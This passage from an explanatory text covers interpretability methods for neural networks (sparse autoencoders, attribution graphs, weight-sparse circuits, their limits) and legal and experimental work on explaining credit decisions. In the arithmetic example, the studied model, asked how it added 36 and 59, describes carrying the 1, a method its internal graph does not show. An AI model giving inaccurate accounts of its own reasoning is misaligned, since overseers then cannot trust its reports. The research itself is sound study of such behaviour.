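| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
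| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A value of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean B or C, but a later layer can tell them apart. For each row, it multiplies the two neurons' values by the row's numbers and adds the products. If only B is present, B's row gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. If A and B occur together, the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.87, and the rows for A and B each give only 0.5 instead of 1. This interference is small on average when features rarely occur together.

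### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network, nobody knows the rows of that table in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to find them. It takes the values x of one layer's neurons and computes

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ) and x̂ = c + Σ aᵢdᵢ

where aᵢ is the strength of internal feature i, dᵢ is its direction (a row of the table), and eᵢ, bᵢ and c are further parameters. Training minimizes

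|x − x̂|² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first part of the training objective makes the autoencoder reproduce the neurons' values, and the second makes it use only a few internal features at a time. There are usually many more internal features than neurons. Researchers then look at the texts in which each feature is strongest and give it a name.

A name given to an internal feature based on examples is only a hypothesis. Researchers test it by changing the feature's strength while the network is running and observing the output. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million internal features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active when a text or picture concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, the model produced statements that it was the bridge. Such a test shows that the feature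 affects the output, but setting it far outside its normal range gives weaker evidence about its ordinary role.

### A circuit from input to output

A list of internal features doesn't show how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* to show these connections. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate what a network's layers compute rather than just reproduce their values. For a single prompt, they keep the attention weights at their original values and add correction terms for the transcoder's errors. Each feature's effect on the next is then its strength multiplied by a fixed weight. The graph shows these effects as arrows, and the software removes the weak ones.

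Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led to the answer "Austin" as follows:

1. The word "Dallas" activates internal features for Dallas, which activate others for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates internal features that raise the probability of naming some capital city.
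3. Both groups activate internal features that favour the word "Austin".
4. A weaker route runs from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model's answer became "Sacramento". This supports the claim that the model looks up the state as an intermediate step. Attribution over the words of the prompt could have shown that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but not that the model had computed "Texas", since that word is not in the prompt.

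Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI combined restriction with reverse engineering in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, two neurons in an early layer detect a quotation mark and register whether it is single or double. A later attention step finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where it determines the output. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything outside the circuit, but failed when they removed the circuit's few connections.

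Circuits in these sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so this method won't soon replace the usual way of training large models.

### How much of the computation these accounts recover

Researchers can measure what an autoencoder misses by putting its imitation x̂ back into the network in place of x. When Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, using an OpenAI autoencoder with 16 million internal features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of its computing power. Ameisen and colleagues tested a transcoder in a small 18-layer model, without the corrections for a particular prompt, and found that the most probable next word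 matched the original model's in about half of cases.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method takes the attention weights as given, so the graphs don't explain them. If the important step in a prompt is selecting which earlier word to use, the graph leaves it out.

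Critics have also questioned whether the internal features belong to the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 internal features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and found that those trained with different random seeds shared just 30% of their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea as the randomization tests for saliency maps. They found that features from networks with random parameters scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained networks. A feature that is easy to name may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned. This makes interventions more important, because a feature that is easy to name may not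 affect the output.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice by trying to detect harmful requests from a model's internal values. A simple weighted sum of the neurons' values did better than detectors built on an autoencoder's features, especially for kinds of request that were not in the training data. As a result, the team made autoencoder research a lower priority. The finding matters most to people who already know what they want to detect, and is less relevant to the search for unexpected mechanisms, where there are no labels to train a detector on.

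### What each route shows about a model's working

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model adds 36 and 59. Almost any way of adding depends on both numbers, so input attributions can't distinguish one method from another. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which the graph did not show.

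| Approach | What it shows about the model's working | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list or sparse tree | All of it | A few rules or splits |
| EBM | All of it, as separate curves and surfaces | Tens of features before the plots become too many |
| Circuit in a weight-sparse network | Nearly all of it for one simple task | Small language models |
| Attribution graph | Some of the steps for one prompt, which interventions can test | Large language models, with hours of work per prompt |
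| Input attribution | Which inputs the output depends on, relative to a baseline, but not the steps in between | Any model, often in seconds |

All of these approaches can be used on tabular data, and researchers have begun to examine the new neural models for tables the way they examine language models. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), which its authors believe is the first analysis of its kind, finds interpretable structure in TabPFN's internal values, but this is far from a complete account of a prediction. *XNNTab* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into a neural network for tables. The resulting model was as accurate as XGBoost on two data sets and slightly less accurate on four. A lender who needs a complete account of every decision can get one from an EBM today, and can measure any loss of accuracy by training a boosted model or a tabular foundation model on the same data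 for comparison.

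## Explanations given to people: legal duties and experiments

A lender that refuses someone credit usually has to explain why, and may base the explanation on attributions. American law requires the main reasons for the refusal, while European law requires an understandable account of how the lender reached the decision. Several experiments have tested whether people can use explanations like these.

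### The reasons in an American refusal letter

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that turns someone down must tell them the main reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. But the lender may name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how it counted or what value would have been enough.

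*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, by researchers at the card company Discover, presents attributions as a way to find the factor that contributed most. For a lender that uses boosted trees, the process might go like this:

1. **Choose a baseline.** The lender decides which applicants to compare this one with, such as everyone who applied last year.
2. **Calculate the attributions.** Interventional TreeSHAP divides the gap between this applicant's score and the baseline average among the features.
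3. **Combine related features.** A model may have four features about card balances that the letter will treat as one reason. Taken separately, each might be too small to make the list.
4. **Rank the reasons.** The lender drops everything that helped the applicant and sorts the rest by size. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
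5. **Put them into words.** A large negative attribution for the number of late payments becomes "delinquent payment history".

The commentary doesn't insist on any one method of choosing reasons. It describes two acceptable ones, both designed for scoring systems that add up points. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark. These are two different baselines, and they can lead to different letters. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 200:

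| Factor | This applicant | Average, all applicants | Gap | Average, just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 70 | −30 | 45 | −5 |
| Late payments | 50 | 60 | −10 | 70 | −20 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 60 | −15 | 47 | −2 |
| Existing debt | 45 | 50 | −5 | 43 | +2 |
| **Total** | **180** | **240** | **−60** | **205** | **−25** |

Because this model only adds up points, each gap is also the factor's marginal Shapley value, with that group as the reference cases. A letter with two reasons would give income and length of credit history under the first method, and late payments and income under the second. Both letters are correct, but the second is probably more useful to someone who wants to reapply, since it compares them with people who only just got credit. The lender doesn't have to name the comparison group in the letter, so the applicant can't tell which one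 the lender used.

A lender can also end up with a baseline that nobody chose. Path-dependent TreeSHAP bases it on the number of training cases that reached each node of the trees. The training data for a model of defaults consist mostly of people who got loans, because nobody knows whether the others would have repaid. The reasons given to applicants may then also depend on the order of the splits in the trees, and when features are correlated, those reasons may change when the lender retrains the model.

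The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, published two circulars on complex models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even if their algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample checklist if none was the real reason.

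The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, but neither contains the warning about post-hoc methods.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

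A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should have disclosed. The expert's list included the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check all this.

The Vienna court then referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The person must be able to understand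 which of their data the company used, so that they can contest the decision.

It is hard to explain a complex model in a way that is both intelligible and true to the procedure "actually applied". An Explainable Boosting Machine with 13 curves and 65 surfaces is completely open, but most customers couldn't understand it. Five weights from a LIME surrogate are easy to understand, but they come from a formula that the company never used. Attributions calculated from the company's own model avoid that problem, though they list influences without describing a procedure.

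The judges didn't discuss any of these methods. They did suggest that for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Attributions don't provide this, but the company can find this out by running its model on changed inputs.

When a company wants to withhold information from a person to protect trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. Austria therefore can't keep its general rule against access that would reveal a trade secret. Under this procedure, some people will receive an explanation that they can't check themselves.

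### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person makes the final choice. The right, set out in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III covers employment, education and, as Mondaq notes, credit assessment.

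It is unclear whether credit applicants can already use this right. The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to December 2, 2027, for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since August 2, 2026, under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

However, the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 but didn't. No court seems to have decided the point. People can still use the GDPR to ask about fully automated refusals.

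### Whether attributions help people predict a model

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict its outputs. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested this with 335 people recruited online, after excluding another 165 who failed questions about how to read the display. Each participant saw cases from one of three data sets, with five features per case, and guessed which of two labels the model had given. They practised on 20 cases with feedback, then took a 72-case test without it.

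One group saw no scores. Another saw signed attribution scores, drawn as bars pointing towards one label or the other. A third saw only the scores that supported the model's output, with the negative ones set to zero. The second and third groups saw scores for half of the test cases. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses.

| | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw scores | 68 | 58 | 61 |
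| Signed attributions, visible | 86 | 95 | 84 |
| Signed attributions, hidden | 80 | 57 | 67 |
| Supporting scores only, visible | 80 | 62 | 65 |
| Supporting scores only, hidden | 74 | 59 | 69 |

Visible attributions helped by 18 to 37 percentage points. Supporting scores alone made a statistically significant difference only on the income data. This is a good reason to show the sign of each score, which many heat maps leave out.

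But the benefit mostly disappeared when the scores were removed. Rawshan and colleagues report that people who had trained with scores still did significantly better without them, but their tables show this in only one of six comparisons, the one for supporting scores on the wine data. On the forest data, people who had been 95% correct when they could see the attributions did no better without them than people who had never seen any.

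The participants' reasoning helps to explain this. The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud during the task, then used computer models of the strategies they heard to infer what the online participants were doing. With signed attributions, practically everyone who wasn't guessing at random added up the bars and chose the label with the larger total. This works best if the attributions are complete. The forest data were the only ones explained with SHAP, which may be why accuracy was highest there. (The other two used LIME.)

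People can add up the bars without knowing anything about the model. The software also has to run the model before it can draw the bars, so it could just as well display the output. The results with the scores hidden are therefore better evidence of what people had learned.

Supporting scores led to more varied reasoning. Between 22% and 35% of participants seemed to ignore them and rely on a few features they had picked themselves. A few participants looked for patterns in the scores and disregarded the features' values. One student guessed the type of wine from whether acidity had a higher score than alcohol.

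### Whether explanations help people find errors

An earlier set of experiments suggests that predicting a model's output and noticing its mistakes are separate skills. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked a total of 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload.

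These weights described a very simple model exactly, so a misleading explanation didn't cause the problem. A list of attributions for a complex model gives people at least as much to look at and may also mislead them.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on planted signals, such as a small tag or a blurred background, and tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods tested, including feature attributions, were ineffective, especially for signals like blur that have no specific location in the image. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a planted signal when the model didn't rely on it, much as in the later watermark study by Clark and colleagues. Explanations would be most valuable for finding the unsuspected signals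 that these methods missed, since someone who already suspects a tag can test for it directly.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the cases came with a model's predictions. The researchers chose at random which clinicians would also see heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

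| Help given | Change in diagnostic accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, predictions only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with heat maps | −9.1 |

Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The heat maps added 1.5 points to the benefit of the standard model, which is less than the margin of error of either figure. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which gave the clinicians a visible warning. Even so, these heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and this difference could also be due to chance.

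Training might help clinicians use such maps, or another kind of explanation might work better. But a hospital can't rely on heat maps to protect its patients from a biased model. It would do better to measure the model's accuracy separately for older patients, which would reveal this bias without any explanation method.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have altered the decision, such as "with an income $10,000 higher, you would have got the loan". In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose finding one by searching for a changed input x′ that minimizes

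λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the person wants and d measures how far x′ is from the real input x. The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching y′, and the search raises it until the output is close enough.

The applicant with 180 points needs 20 more. Suppose that every $1,000 of extra income adds 2 points, and that each of the applicant's two late payments costs 10. Then there are at least three ways to reach the pass mark:

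| Change | Distance if incomes typically differ by $20,000 | Distance if they typically differ by $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 more income | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| No late payments | 2 | 2 |
| $5,000 more income and one late payment fewer | 1.25 | 2.25 |

To compare dollars with late payments, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's typical spread. The table uses a spread of one late payment. The smallest change is then a higher income if incomes vary widely, and no late payments if they don't. The measure of distance therefore affects a counterfactual much as the baseline affects an attribution, and the applicant is just as unlikely to know about it.

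In other ways, a counterfactual is the more practical explanation. It concerns the decision itself and includes the size of the change needed to alter it, which an American refusal letter need not include. Anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model once. It is also close to what the EU Court of Justice suggested for credit profiles, and a company can provide it without revealing its formula.

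A counterfactual explanation includes only the features that change. Suppose the lender subtracts 30 points from the score of every applicant in one district. An applicant from that district could receive a correct counterfactual about income without learning that the district lowered their score. An attribution with a suitable baseline would show this effect, so counterfactuals are a poor way to look for discrimination unless the search deliberately varies the features in question. A counterfactual also doesn't show the size of the other features' effects, and it describes the model at only one point besides the applicant's own. In a more complex model, an applicant might be approved with $10,000 more income but rejected with $20,000 more.

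Applicants may also read a counterfactual explanation as advice, which it often isn't. They can't undo a late payment, and a real pay rise might change other features too. The lender may also have retrained its model by the time they reapply. A search for counterfactuals can leave out features that people can't change and offer several routes to approval, but there is no guarantee that any of them will still work next year.

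For a few features, a lender could instead show the applicant's individual conditional expectation curves with the approval threshold marked. Each curve would show every value at which the decision changes when only that feature changes, but not the effect of changing several features together. Rawshan and colleagues asked people to predict outputs, not the effects of changing an input, so the results in *CoAX* don't settle whether applicants would find these curves easier to use than attributions or single counterfactuals.
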